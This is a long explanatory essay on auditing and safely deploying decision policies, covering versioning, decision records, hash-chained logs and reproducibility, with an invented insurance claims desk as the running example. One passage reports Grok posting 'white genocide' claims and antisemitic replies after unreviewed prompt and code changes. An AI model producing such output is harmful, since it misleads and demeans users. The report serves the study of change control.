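# Making Decision Policies Auditable and Safe to Deploy: Versioning, Reproducibility, Replay, Shadow Evaluation, Staged Rollout and Reversal

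## What is a decision policy, and what must people be able to do with it once it is in use?

A decision policy is a rule that takes the information available about a case and returns an action. A bank uses one to approve or block card payments, and a news website uses one to pick the top story on its front page. The idea is old and has many names. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than fifteen research communities that study such rules. These communities include control engineering, where a policy is called a "control law", and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

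A policy π takes a context x and returns an action a, and an outcome r follows later. The context is all the information available to the policy when it made the decision. The outcome is what happened after the action, and people usually reduce it to a number such as money lost. Some policies return probabilities instead of a single action. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) writes such a policy as π(· | x), a probability distribution over the available actions, from which one action is drawn at random. Such a policy might pay a claim with probability 0.9 and ask for paperwork with probability 0.1, so identical claims could lead to different actions.

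A rule can be a decision policy regardless of where it came from. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) puts lookup tables, the trader's "buy low, sell high" and neural networks in the same class because each maps a situation to an action. The definition also covers language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model picks a step, calls a tool and uses the result to decide what to do next. The boundary of an agent's policy is harder to define. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the policy into the base model and the scaffold, the surrounding software that sets the prompts, routes the tool calls and manages memory. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have different policies if their scaffolds differ.

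That paper counts the tools as part of the environment, which suits an experiment where every agent gets identical tools. This is risky for an organisation that has to explain a past decision, because a database tool that starts returning different fields can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new prompt would. Contexts also vary more for agents. *OLIVIA* (2026), a method for adapting agents while they run, treats each step as a separate decision. The context for each decision is the task plus everything that has happened so far, so two decisions rarely share a context.

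Many policies can also gather information before they decide a case. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) describes an agent as choosing between exploration actions, each of which has a cost, and a commit action that ends the task. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates a similar distinction with a Rubik's Cube. Turning the whole cube reveals a hidden side without changing the puzzle, while turning one face changes it. An information-gathering action, such as ordering a test or querying a database, is like turning the whole cube because its purpose is to learn more before deciding. An external action changes something outside the policy, such as a bank balance or a file. The distinction matters because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, an operator can always discard information that an agent has gathered, but a change to the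 outside world may be irreversible.

The line is less clear than the cube suggests. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool by its effect, as pure, read, write or destructive. "Destructive" covers anything nobody can take back, including moving money and sending an email, because the recipients have read it. So an email that asks a customer for a receipt is irreversible, even though its purpose is to gather information. The tool's label doesn't show that purpose. To show it, as Liu and colleagues point out, the record has to include the decision that was pending at the time.

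### The claims desk

Consider an invented insurer whose claims desk can do four things with a claim: pay it, refuse it, ask for a receipt, or pass it to a person. (All figures for this desk are illustrative.) The incumbent, which is the policy now in use, is a short rule that a manager wrote by hand:

- under £200, pay at once;
- from £200 to £2,000, ask for a receipt, which costs the desk £5 in handling;
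- above £2,000, pass the claim to a person.

If the receipt matches the claim, the desk pays. If it doesn't, a person takes over. The incumbent never refuses anybody by itself.

The candidate, the policy proposed as a replacement, is a model trained on the desk's past claims. It uses the item, the claimant's history and the wording of the claim as well as the amount, and it can choose any of the four actions for a claim of any size. It might pay for a £900 boiler repair at once, ask for a receipt for a £120 phone, or refuse a claim.

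The current policy spends £5 on every mid-sized claim, even when a receipt could not change the decision. Ding and colleagues find the same rigidity in much more sophisticated systems, such as coding agents that always start by reading the existing code.

Real insurers have already automated parts of this work, and they differ in which steps they let software take on its own. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) reports that the company fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 and sent uncertain cases to people. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven software agents that work on Australian claims under A$500 for food spoiled in power cuts. The agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud and recommend an amount, and a person then makes the payment decision. Potential rejections go to experienced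 claims handlers, so the invented candidate, which can refuse a claim unaided, would have more authority than those agents.

### Why decisions are harder to check than predictions

If a model labels a photograph of a dog "cat", the true label shows that this answer was wrong and whether any other answer would have been right. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, who built a Microsoft system called the Decision Service, contrast this with the partial feedback a news site gets when it chooses a story for a reader (*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, 2016). If the site shows a sports story, it learns whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on the politics story it held back.

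*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical notation Y(d) for the outcome that would follow if the institution made decision d. A claim has one such outcome if it is paid and another if it is refused, and the claims desk sees only the outcome of the decision it made. When the incumbent policy pays a £150 claim that the candidate policy would have refused, the record shows the payment but not whether a refusal would have stopped a fraud or lost an honest customer.

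A policy can use good predictions and still choose the wrong action. The usual way to turn a prediction into a policy is to act whenever a risk score exceeds a threshold, and the same paper contrasts this with acting where the action would change the outcome most. These two approaches can select very different cases. Suppose claims for stolen cash have the desk's highest fraud scores. A policy that asks for receipts wherever fraud looks likely will ask for them on these claims, but nobody has a receipt for cash, so the £5 spent on asking is wasted.

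Partial feedback comes in degrees, though. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before giving up on an unresponsive virtual machine. Its records showed when machines recovered on their own, so Agarwal and colleagues could work out how much time any shorter wait would have wasted. They estimated a 19% cut in wasted time. Asking for a receipt is similar to waiting. When a claimant sends a valid one, the desk knows that paying at once would have produced the same payment and saved £5. When the claimant doesn't reply, it knows much less. Only the more cautious policy provides this extra information, because once a system starts giving up on machines early, its records no longer show which of them would have recovered.

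Outcomes also arrive late, and some arrive later than others. A wrongly refused claimant complains within days, but a wrongly paid claim goes unnoticed until an investigation months later, if there is one. Say the desk compares its actions after thirty days. By then, eight of 100 refusals have led to a successful complaint, while none of 100 payments has turned out to be fraudulent, although six eventually will, so paying appears to produce no errors. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this kind of distortion on news data by letting the clicks on two popular articles arrive before the rest. The policy trained on that data looked 1.3 times as good in training as it was on later data. Their remedy is to wait equally long for every action's outcome before using any of them. The wait was ten minutes on a news site, but it might be a year for insurance fraud, by which time fraudsters may have changed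 their methods.

The policy's choices also shape the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe reoffending only among the defendants it released. Similarly, a lender that learns only from the loans it granted learns only about people its previous model approved. At the claims desk, the incumbent policy never asks for a receipt below £200, so the desk doesn't know how many of those claims would have failed the test. Claimants can adapt too, and if they learn that small claims go through unchecked, the desk should expect many claims just below £200.

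In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies a setting similar to the claims desk, a fraud team that approves low-scoring events, reviews middling ones and blocks high-scoring ones. The true labels for the events the system handled automatically today haven't come in yet. Deng proves that these decisions could be all right or all wrong, and either would be consistent with everything the team has observed so far. No test can therefore certify the current error rate unless someone assumes a link between past cases and present ones.

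Deng has people audit a random sample of events, including ones the machine would have handled alone, and requires managers to state in advance how fast they think the risk can drift. In trials on three financial-crime datasets, with simulated audits and an assumption of no drift, this justified automating 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of events. The human workload was still 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%. For each dataset, the two figures add up to more than 100% because the workload includes audits of automated events, which covered nearly a quarter of all events in the last dataset. I don't think these audits are wasteful, because they provide the evidence needed to justify automation.

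### Auditing, debugging and safe deployment

Once a policy is in use, people need to audit it, debug it and deploy changes to it safely. Auditing means establishing what the policy decided, which version made the decision and what information it used. Debugging means looking for the cause of a wrong decision. Safe deployment means being able to test a change, limit its reach and withdraw it.

For auditing, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the standard that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after a run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the auditor's task into questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also allows a verdict of "undecidable" alongside "comply" and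 "violate". Suppose the insurer forbids refusing claims above £500 without a person's approval, and the log shows that the desk refused an £800 claim. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the desk broke the rule, however many entries the log holds.

An audit can find no problems and still not explain a mistake. Suppose the candidate wrongly refuses a £1,400 claim, even though the right version was running, the record is complete and a person approved the refusal. The cause could be a scanner that read the receipt as £140, an out-of-date table of what the insurance covers, or the model itself. Retraining the model would not correct the scanner or the table. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, finds that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

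*ECHO* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, proposes a deployment test. A candidate policy replaces the deployed one only if it improves quality by a set margin, doesn't raise the risk of unsupported answers and stays under a cost ceiling. The developers must fix the thresholds and test cases before they see any results, and they can't reuse cases that they used to build the candidate. The paper's own experiment doesn't promote any policy to deployment, so it offers no evidence that the test catches bad candidates.

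### Six properties

Six engineering properties support these jobs. Versioning gives each fixed combination of code, model weights, prompts, thresholds, tools and data tables its own permanent identity. Reproducibility is the ability to get the same decision again from the same version and context. Replay reruns a recorded case, either unchanged or with one thing altered. For example, *DNative-Twin* (2026) reruns a purchase request from the recorded inputs without placing another order. Shadow evaluation runs a candidate version on live cases while the current version continues to make the decisions. Staged rollout gives the candidate authority over a growing share of cases or kinds of action, with a test before each increase. Reversibility combines rollback to an earlier version with compensating actions, such as a refund after a wrong charge.

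| Property | Job it mainly serves | Other property it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | All three | None of the others |
| Reproducibility | Auditing, debugging | Versioning |
| Replay | Debugging, and early tests of a candidate | Versioning and reproducibility |
| Shadow evaluation | Safe deployment | Versioning |
| Staged rollout | Safe deployment | Versioning and reversibility |
| Reversibility | Safe deployment | Versioning, for rollback |

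Most of the dependencies are on versioning. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a system that checks the actions of business agents against rules, links each old request to a hash of the old policy, a short fingerprint computed from the policy's contents. Without that link, a replay would run last year's claim through this year's rules. Replay also needs reproducibility. If the desk gives two different answers to the same unaltered claim, a third run with a corrected receipt provides little evidence of whether the correction affected the answer.

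The ability to reverse a policy must be in place early, even though people use it last. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical path from offline tests through simulation, replay and shadow mode to a small live trial, and allows full deployment only after the team has tested rollback and monitoring. At the claims desk, even the small trial involves real money, so the insurer should have a working way to return to the incumbent policy before it pays any claims under the candidate.

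## What must be versioned and recorded for a decision to be traceable?

The insurer can return to the incumbent only if it has kept an exact copy. An auditor needs the same copy to work out why the desk treated a claim as it did. For the hand-written rule, the copy is a few lines of text, but the candidate has many more parts. Suppose a hosted language model reads the wording of each claim, the insurer's own trained model scores the claim, and ordinary code turns the score into probabilities for the four actions. A change to any part in this table could change a decision.

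| Part of the policy | At the claims desk | A change that could alter a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that combines the scores and picks an action | After a timeout, the program now passes the claim to a person instead of trying again |
| Model weights | The numbers that the scoring model learned | Retraining lowers the scores of phone claims |
| Prompt and settings | The language model's instructions and reasoning limit | A request for shorter summaries drops the detail that the phone was already cracked |
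| Tool descriptions | The text that explains what the claims-history tool returns | "Claims in the past year" becomes "all claims" |
| Thresholds | The fraud score above which the desk never pays at once | 0.30 becomes 0.35 |
| Feature calculations | The count of a claimant's recent claims | "Recent" grows from 12 months to 24 |
| Lookup tables | Typical repair prices | The price of a boiler repair rises from £700 to £950 |
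| Retrieved documents | The insurance terms that a search tool finds | The search index now holds next year's terms |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier contacts with the claimant | A mistaken note about fraud survives from an old case |

Feature calculations are easy to forget because they often belong to another team. When Agarwal and colleagues deployed the Decision Service at TrackRevenue, a company that chooses landing pages for adverts, they tried to reproduce a click statistic the company already used. Getting consistent results took several weeks, partly because TrackRevenue's way of collecting the statistic had changed over time.

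Retrieved documents and memory belong partly to the policy version and partly to the context. The policy version should identify the exact state of the whole collection, and each decision record should include the passages the policy read.

### Content hashes

A label such as "version 12" can be unreliable because someone can edit a threshold without changing the label. A content hash avoids this problem because it is computed from the file's bytes. SHA-256, for example, converts a file of any length into a 64-character string. The same bytes always give the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

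To identify a version of the whole policy, the insurer hashes each part, lists the parts' names and hashes in a file called a manifest, and uses the manifest's hash as the version's identifier. Changing the fraud threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 changes the hash of the threshold file, which changes the manifest and therefore the identifier.

Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so the insurer has to keep the files as well. The hash also depends on the file's exact bytes, so reordering two lines of a table changes the identifier even if every decision stays the same. This is inconvenient, but much less serious than having two different policies with the same name.

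The desk should compute the identifier from the files that are running, not from the ones it meant to install. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal distributes the rules for its language-model traffic as versioned bundles. If a server fails to load a new bundle, it continues to use the last good one. This keeps the service safe, but a decision may then come from an older version than the latest one published.

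### When a provider changes the model behind a name

The insurer can't hash a hosted model, because the provider holds the weights. It has only the model's name, and some names are designed to be reassigned to different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company changed the model behind the name `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A log entry with only this name doesn't identify the model that answered. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

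A version number in a model's name doesn't always identify the model that responds. Since 8 October, requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` have automatically gone to `gemini-3.8-flash` (Google, 2026). A customer who specified 3.7 now gets answers from a different model and may not realize it without seeing the announcement.

Other names are more stable. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights or configuration behind a model ID. But the software around the model can change, including the safety classifiers and the logic that samples each word, and these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Fixes can cause larger ones. On 25 September, OpenAI repaired a fault that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. A claims desk that used either model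 to read photographed receipts could have got different readings of the same receipt on 24 and 26 September, while its log showed the same model name for both.

Such changes can be large. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) recounts Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou's comparison of GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52.0% to 10.0%, because the later version added formatting that broke them. These models are obsolete, but the formatting problem still shows that a model can break the code that reads its answers without getting worse at its task.

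Providers eventually retire even models with fixed names. According to Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, while OpenAI promises six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) lists one such six-month notice, given on 2 June for three image models to be retired on 1 December. Complaints about refused claims can easily arrive after the notice period ends. The insurer could avoid the problem by running a model whose weights it can download, hash and keep. If it uses a hosted model, it should assume that it won't be able to rerun the model and store the model's full answer.

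The desk can also send the provider the same fifty old claims every morning and compare the answers. This would probably catch a change as large as the ones in 2023, but it can't rule out smaller changes, because hosted models vary a little from run to run.

### Untracked changes to prompts and settings

An organisation can also lose track of changes that its own staff make. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, and Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the review process for prompts.

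xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change, as Newsday (2025) reported, and it didn't include the altered text. Outsiders had to infer what had happened from the replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its history. In July 2025 Grok failed again, posting antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update to other code had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. A review of prompt edits might not have caught this failure, because the edit that caused it was to code. Simon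 Willison, who writes a blog about language models, noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the failure appeared nowhere in its published prompt history. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a prompt.

Settings can matter as much as prompts. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model:

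- On 4 March 2026 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Performance on one evaluation fell by 3%, and the company withdrew the line four days later.

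Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) describes how an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 stored session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Her files could show that behaviour had changed, but an investigator would also need the settings and software version behind each session to separate the three causes.

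### When the version changes in the middle of a run

A policy that decides in milliseconds is rarely updated partway through a decision, but an agent may be, because it may wait days for a reply. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026), from Restate, a company that sells software for long-running programs, gives the example of an agent that checks payments for fraud. A tool returns a highly suspicious risk score of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the agent acts on the score, the developers install a new version in which the scale runs from 0 to 100. The agent resumes with the stored 8 and the new tool description, reads the score as 8 out of 100, and lets the payment through. Nothing crashes, and the new version correctly handles every payment that starts after the update.

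The same thing can happen with permissions. If the rules change after a person approves an action, the agent may treat the old approval as valid under the new rules. At the claims desk, an employee might approve a £900 payment when the rules require a matching receipt for all payments. If a new version drops that requirement before the receipt arrives, the agent could pay without the receipt the employee expected.

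Van Dongen and Guardiani propose that developers install each new version alongside the old ones, without overwriting anything, and that each run finish on the version it started with. The old versions then need security patches and sometimes their own servers. An old version may also contain the fault that the new one corrects. For these cases, van Dongen and Guardiani allow operators to deliberately move a run to a new version, leaving a trace of the move.

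Hosted services don't always follow these rules. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let developers replace the tools in a running agent session, and some of the new tools take effect at the next model call. A single version recorded for the whole run would then be wrong for some steps, so the desk should record the version at every step.

### A decision record for one claim

Explaining a decision requires both the version, which identifies the rule, and the facts of the case. Here is a full decision record, with illustrative values, for one claim at the invented desk under a candidate policy that sometimes chooses at random.

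| Field | Stored value | Why the desk can't rely on looking it up later |
|---|---|---|
| Event key | Claim 48213, decision 1 | One claim can involve several decisions, and matching them up afterwards by name and date is guesswork |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07 | The claims database shows only when someone last edited the claim |
| Policy version | The manifest's hash | Two versions may have been running that morning |
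| Hosted model | The name the desk requested and any name the provider returned | The provider may have moved the name since |
| Context | £640 laptop, dropped; customer for six years; one earlier claim; the full wording of the claim | The customer may have claimed again, so today's history would show two earlier claims |
| Retrieved text | The paragraph on accidental damage | The insurer may have reworded it |
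| Pending decision | Whether to pay the claim | The email to the customer doesn't show what the receipt was for |
| Available actions | Pay, refuse, ask for a receipt, pass to a person | A manager may have switched off refusals for a week |
| Probabilities | Pay 0.80, ask 0.15, pass on 0.04, refuse 0.01 | Recomputing them needs the exact version and context, and the hosted model may be gone |
| Random number | 0.873 | Without it, an unlikely action looks like a fault |
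| Chosen action | Ask for a receipt | Other systems store what happened, not what the policy chose |
| Action carried out | Ask for a receipt; no override or approval | An employee's later correction may hide who acted first |
| Outcome | 16 November: receipt for £640 arrived, desk paid | Not known yet, so the desk adds it later under the same event key |

The random number explains why the candidate policy asked for a receipt even though it had an 80% chance of paying this claim at once. The desk's code divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the actions. A number below 0.80 means paying at once, 0.80 to 0.95 means asking for a receipt, and the rest is split between the other two actions. The draw was 0.873, which falls in the range for asking, so the policy worked as intended.

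The desk should also record the propensity, the probability of the action it took, which here is 0.15. People will need this number if they later use the record to estimate how another policy would have performed. A language model might not supply it. For example, OpenAI doesn't let customers see the probabilities of the words GPT-6 Astra writes or adjust how randomly it chooses them. If the desk wants known propensities, its own code should make the random choice after the model has given its assessment.

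For an agent, one record per claim isn't enough, because the agent makes many smaller choices along the way. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in an unchangeable entry, with the model version and sampling settings. In tests, this took 23 millionths of a second per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. The delay is unlikely to be a problem, but the test agents had only three steps and used simulated models. A real agent's context can be far longer, so its records would need more storage. An important limitation is that if a step reads a clock or a database without passing the result through a recorded call, the entry doesn't contain what the step read.

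### How the Decision Service kept its records

Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service around records of this kind a decade ago, and it's still one of the most complete designs. It repeats four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy.

In the explore step, a website sends the context and an event key, and the service returns an action chosen partly at random. On the MSN home page, the service picked an article at random 33% of the time and otherwise showed the one its current model ranked highest. With ten articles, the highest-ranked one would have a propensity of 0.67 + 0.033 = 0.703, and each of the others 0.033.

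The log step stores the context, action and propensity at the moment of the decision. When a click arrives, the service uses the event key to match it to its decision. The learn step trains the model on the completed records, and the deploy step stores each new model under its own identifier. MSN's servers received a new model every five minutes, up to 288 a day, so the date alone would not have been enough to identify which policy chose an article. The service therefore stored the policy identifier with every decision.

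The Decision Service makes randomized decisions repeatable by computing its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that fully determines them. It builds the seed from the event key and the application's name, so anyone who reruns a decision with the same key and name gets the same draw. Including the name prevents two applications that use the same key from making correlated choices.

Tracing a decision also requires a record of how the model was trained. A model that learns continuously depends on the order of its examples, and messages from many servers can arrive out of order. The service therefore records the order in which the learner processed the examples, along with events such as a daily reset that makes the learner more responsive to new data. This record lets the team retrain any past model exactly, though they hadn't tested this with a learner spread over several machines.

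#### What happens when the records are wrong

To measure the damage from bad records, Agarwal and colleagues used 80% of a day's MSN data for training and 20% for testing. They introduced one error at a time into the training data, trained a policy, and compared its predicted performance with its performance on the test data. With correct data, the two were always within 5% of each other.

| Error | How they simulated it | Gap between predicted and test performance |
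|---|---|---|
| Overridden action | Replaced 10% of the actions and kept the old probabilities | 3.0 times |
| Decision leaked into the features | Added a feature that marked the chosen action | 8.7 times |
| Deleted feature | Removed readers' demographic details | 2.4 times |
| Modified feature | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 times |

The first error happens when an editor pins a story to the top of the page and the log records the editor's story with the probability of the story the policy chose. Learning methods divide by this probability, so a wrong value can give a click far too much weight. The claims record therefore has separate fields for the chosen action and the action carried out.

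The leak was the most damaging error. In training, the extra feature revealed which action the policy had taken, but the feature is missing from a new case because no action has been taken yet. A claims desk could make this mistake by training on a database table with a "receipt requested" column, which employees fill in only after the decision. The feature errors arise in a similar way. If the log stores a pointer to a database entry instead of its value, the entry may have changed or been deleted by the time anyone reads it.

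Both performance figures are estimates from one day of stored data on one website, not live click rates. The factors of 3.0 and 8.7 won't carry over to insurance. But the team had encountered all four errors in real deployments, and the training estimate didn't give a reliable warning in any of these tests because it came from the same faulty data.

Good records also helped the team find faults. They reran periods of training offline and looked for where the results diverged from the online run, which sometimes revealed that the system had dropped data. When one MSN model performed badly, the team could reproduce the run, so they were able to rule out their own components and turn to Vowpal Wabbit, the underlying learning software. They had started the model from an earlier one trained on too narrow a range of data, which triggered a bug that reset the limits on the software's predictions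 to values that didn't fit the real rewards of −1 and 0. Agarwal and colleagues say that reproducibility helped them diagnose numerous failures, but they give no count and no comparison with a team that lacked it.

### Freezing a version without letting the policy go stale

Having to store and test a new version for every change discourages updates, but a policy that isn't updated can soon perform much worse. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and didn't update it. On the second day, it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. The comparison slightly favors the newer policies, which were tested on the same day's data they were trained on, but news clearly goes out of date fast.

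The Decision Service shows that a policy can keep learning while each version stays fixed. Nobody can review 288 models a day, so people have to approve the learning procedure and rely on automatic checks of the models it produces. That seems reasonable for news stories, where a bad choice loses a few clicks. A wrong refusal harms a claimant much more. The desk also waits months for reliable evidence of fraud, so it would gain little from a new model every five minutes. A monthly version that people have time to examine is probably better, with a faster route for urgent corrections.

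### Showing that nobody altered the log

An auditor also has to consider that someone may have edited the records after a complaint. A hash-chained log makes such edits visible. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins them together, and H is the hash function. If an employee changes record 5,000 from "refuse" to "pass to a person", the stored hashes for that record and every later one no longer match the recomputed hashes.

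The employee could still recompute the later hashes and produce a chain that looks intact. To prevent this, the desk has to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor receives it every evening, nobody can change or delete yesterday's records without creating a mismatch. The current day's entries can still be changed without detection. Outcomes and corrections must be added as new entries, because editing old ones would break the chain.

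The chain proves that an entry hasn't changed since the auditor received the hash, but not that the entry was true. If the scanner misread a receipt, the log will preserve the wrong amount. The chain also can't reveal a decision that was never logged, so the auditor should compare the log with an independent source, such as the bank's list of payments.

### Keeping personal data out of the record

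A complete record of a claim can contain a name, an address, bank details and a medical history. The desk should remove what it doesn't need before it writes the record, because removing it later leaves copies in backups and breaks the chain in a hash-chained log. Chawla and Koul redact passwords and other sensitive values before they store anything.

Redaction can also remove the reason for a decision. PayPal faces the same problem when it filters personal data from requests to outside model providers. Sasidharan and colleagues point out that a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date of birth. Their gateway can instead replace a value with a realistic substitute in the same format, and restore the original in the answer. A substitute keeps the sentence readable, but a false date of birth could still put a claimant on the wrong side of an age limit. The desk could avoid this by computing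 "over 65: yes" first and giving the policy only that result. The filters also miss some personal data, and PayPal presents them as a way to reduce exposure, not as a guarantee.

If the desk filters the context before passing it to both the policy and the log, the log records exactly what the policy saw. Filtering only the log removes details the policy saw, so a rerun from the log may produce a different decision. Some details will have to stay in both because the policy needs them.

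For those details, the desk can encrypt each claimant's data with a separate key, store the encrypted data outside the log, and put only its hash in the chain. When the law or the insurer's own rules require deletion, the desk destroys the key. The chain still passes its check, but nobody can read the data. A plain hash of the original value would protect it much less. For example, a century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches.

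## Can the same decision be produced twice?

The insurer should be able to rerun an old claim if it has a complete decision record and the stored policy version. Whether the result counts as the same decision depends on how closely it has to match the original.

| Standard | What has to match at the claims desk | Job that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every number the policy computes, to the last binary digit | Debugging |
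| Same action | The choice to pay, refuse, ask for a receipt or pass the claim on | Auditing |
| Same distribution of actions | How often each action comes up over many runs | Performance claims |

An auditor who reruns an £800 refusal wants to know whether this policy version refuses this claim. If the fraud score was 0.4137 the first time and is 0.4138 now, the difference matters only if a threshold lies between the two. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) defines equivalence on this basis. Before a run, the organisation lists the properties of the result that later steps use, and two results are equivalent if those properties agree. Two differently worded summaries of a claim are equivalent if both lead to a payment. If the desk also sends the summary to the claimant, the wording belongs on the list too.

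Debugging is easier when reruns produce identical bits, because any difference after a change must then come from that change. For a performance claim, such as "the candidate settles 70% of claims without a person", reruns need to produce the same distribution of results, because repeating one run exactly would only repeat any luck in its result.

The same system can do well by one of the three standards and badly by another. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the same 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server traffic and changed nothing else. The text of the solution changed on 790 problems, so the model failed the strictest standard on about 60% of them. The final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

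### Where the variation comes from

Some policies deliberately choose actions or words partly at random. The desk can repeat its own random choices by storing each draw or by computing it from the event key, as the Decision Service does. It has less control over a hosted model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that some current frontier models don't accept a temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is.

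Clocks and external lookups can change a decision even if the policy contains no randomness or machine learning. The incumbent at the claims desk uses only the amount, so it will treat a £150 claim the same way in ten years. Suppose the manager lets it convert foreign claims at the current day's exchange rate. At £0.86 to the euro, a €232 claim is worth £199.52 and the desk pays at once. A week later, at £0.87, the same claim is worth £201.84 and the desk asks for a receipt, although nobody has edited the rule. Similarly, if a rule refuses claims made within 30 days of buying cover but its code reads the current time, a claim refused today would pass this rule in a rerun next year. The remedy is to pass the exchange rate and the time to the rule as inputs, and to store both in the decision record.

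The order of events can also matter. Suppose the desk pays a household's first claim each month and sends any others to a person. Two claims from one household arrive in the same second and go to different servers. Whichever server updates the database first pays its claim, and a rerun could pay the other one instead. If both servers read the database before either updates it, the desk pays both. To make the result repeatable, the desk has to number the claims as they arrive and process each household's claims in that order.

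Order even affects addition. Computers usually store numbers with a limited count of significant digits, in a format called floating point, and round after each step:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a less extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals when the program shuffled their order.

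### How other people's requests can change an answer

A language model often gives different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). A common explanation is the way graphics processors, or GPUs, add numbers. A GPU has many cores working at once, and if they add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order of addition changes from run to run.

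Races between parallel operations do sometimes make a model's numbers vary between runs, but rarely. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found them only in certain routines that unpack compressed weights. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave varying numbers with one such routine and identical numbers with another. Thinking Machines Lab found no such races in the calculations a model normally uses to produce text, and traced the variation to batch size.

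A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for its own share of the output. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. The two methods group the numbers differently, so they round differently. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same requests at the same moments, but a customer doesn't control other customers' requests.

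These differences are tiny, and the same token usually still scores highest. But if two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide between them, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

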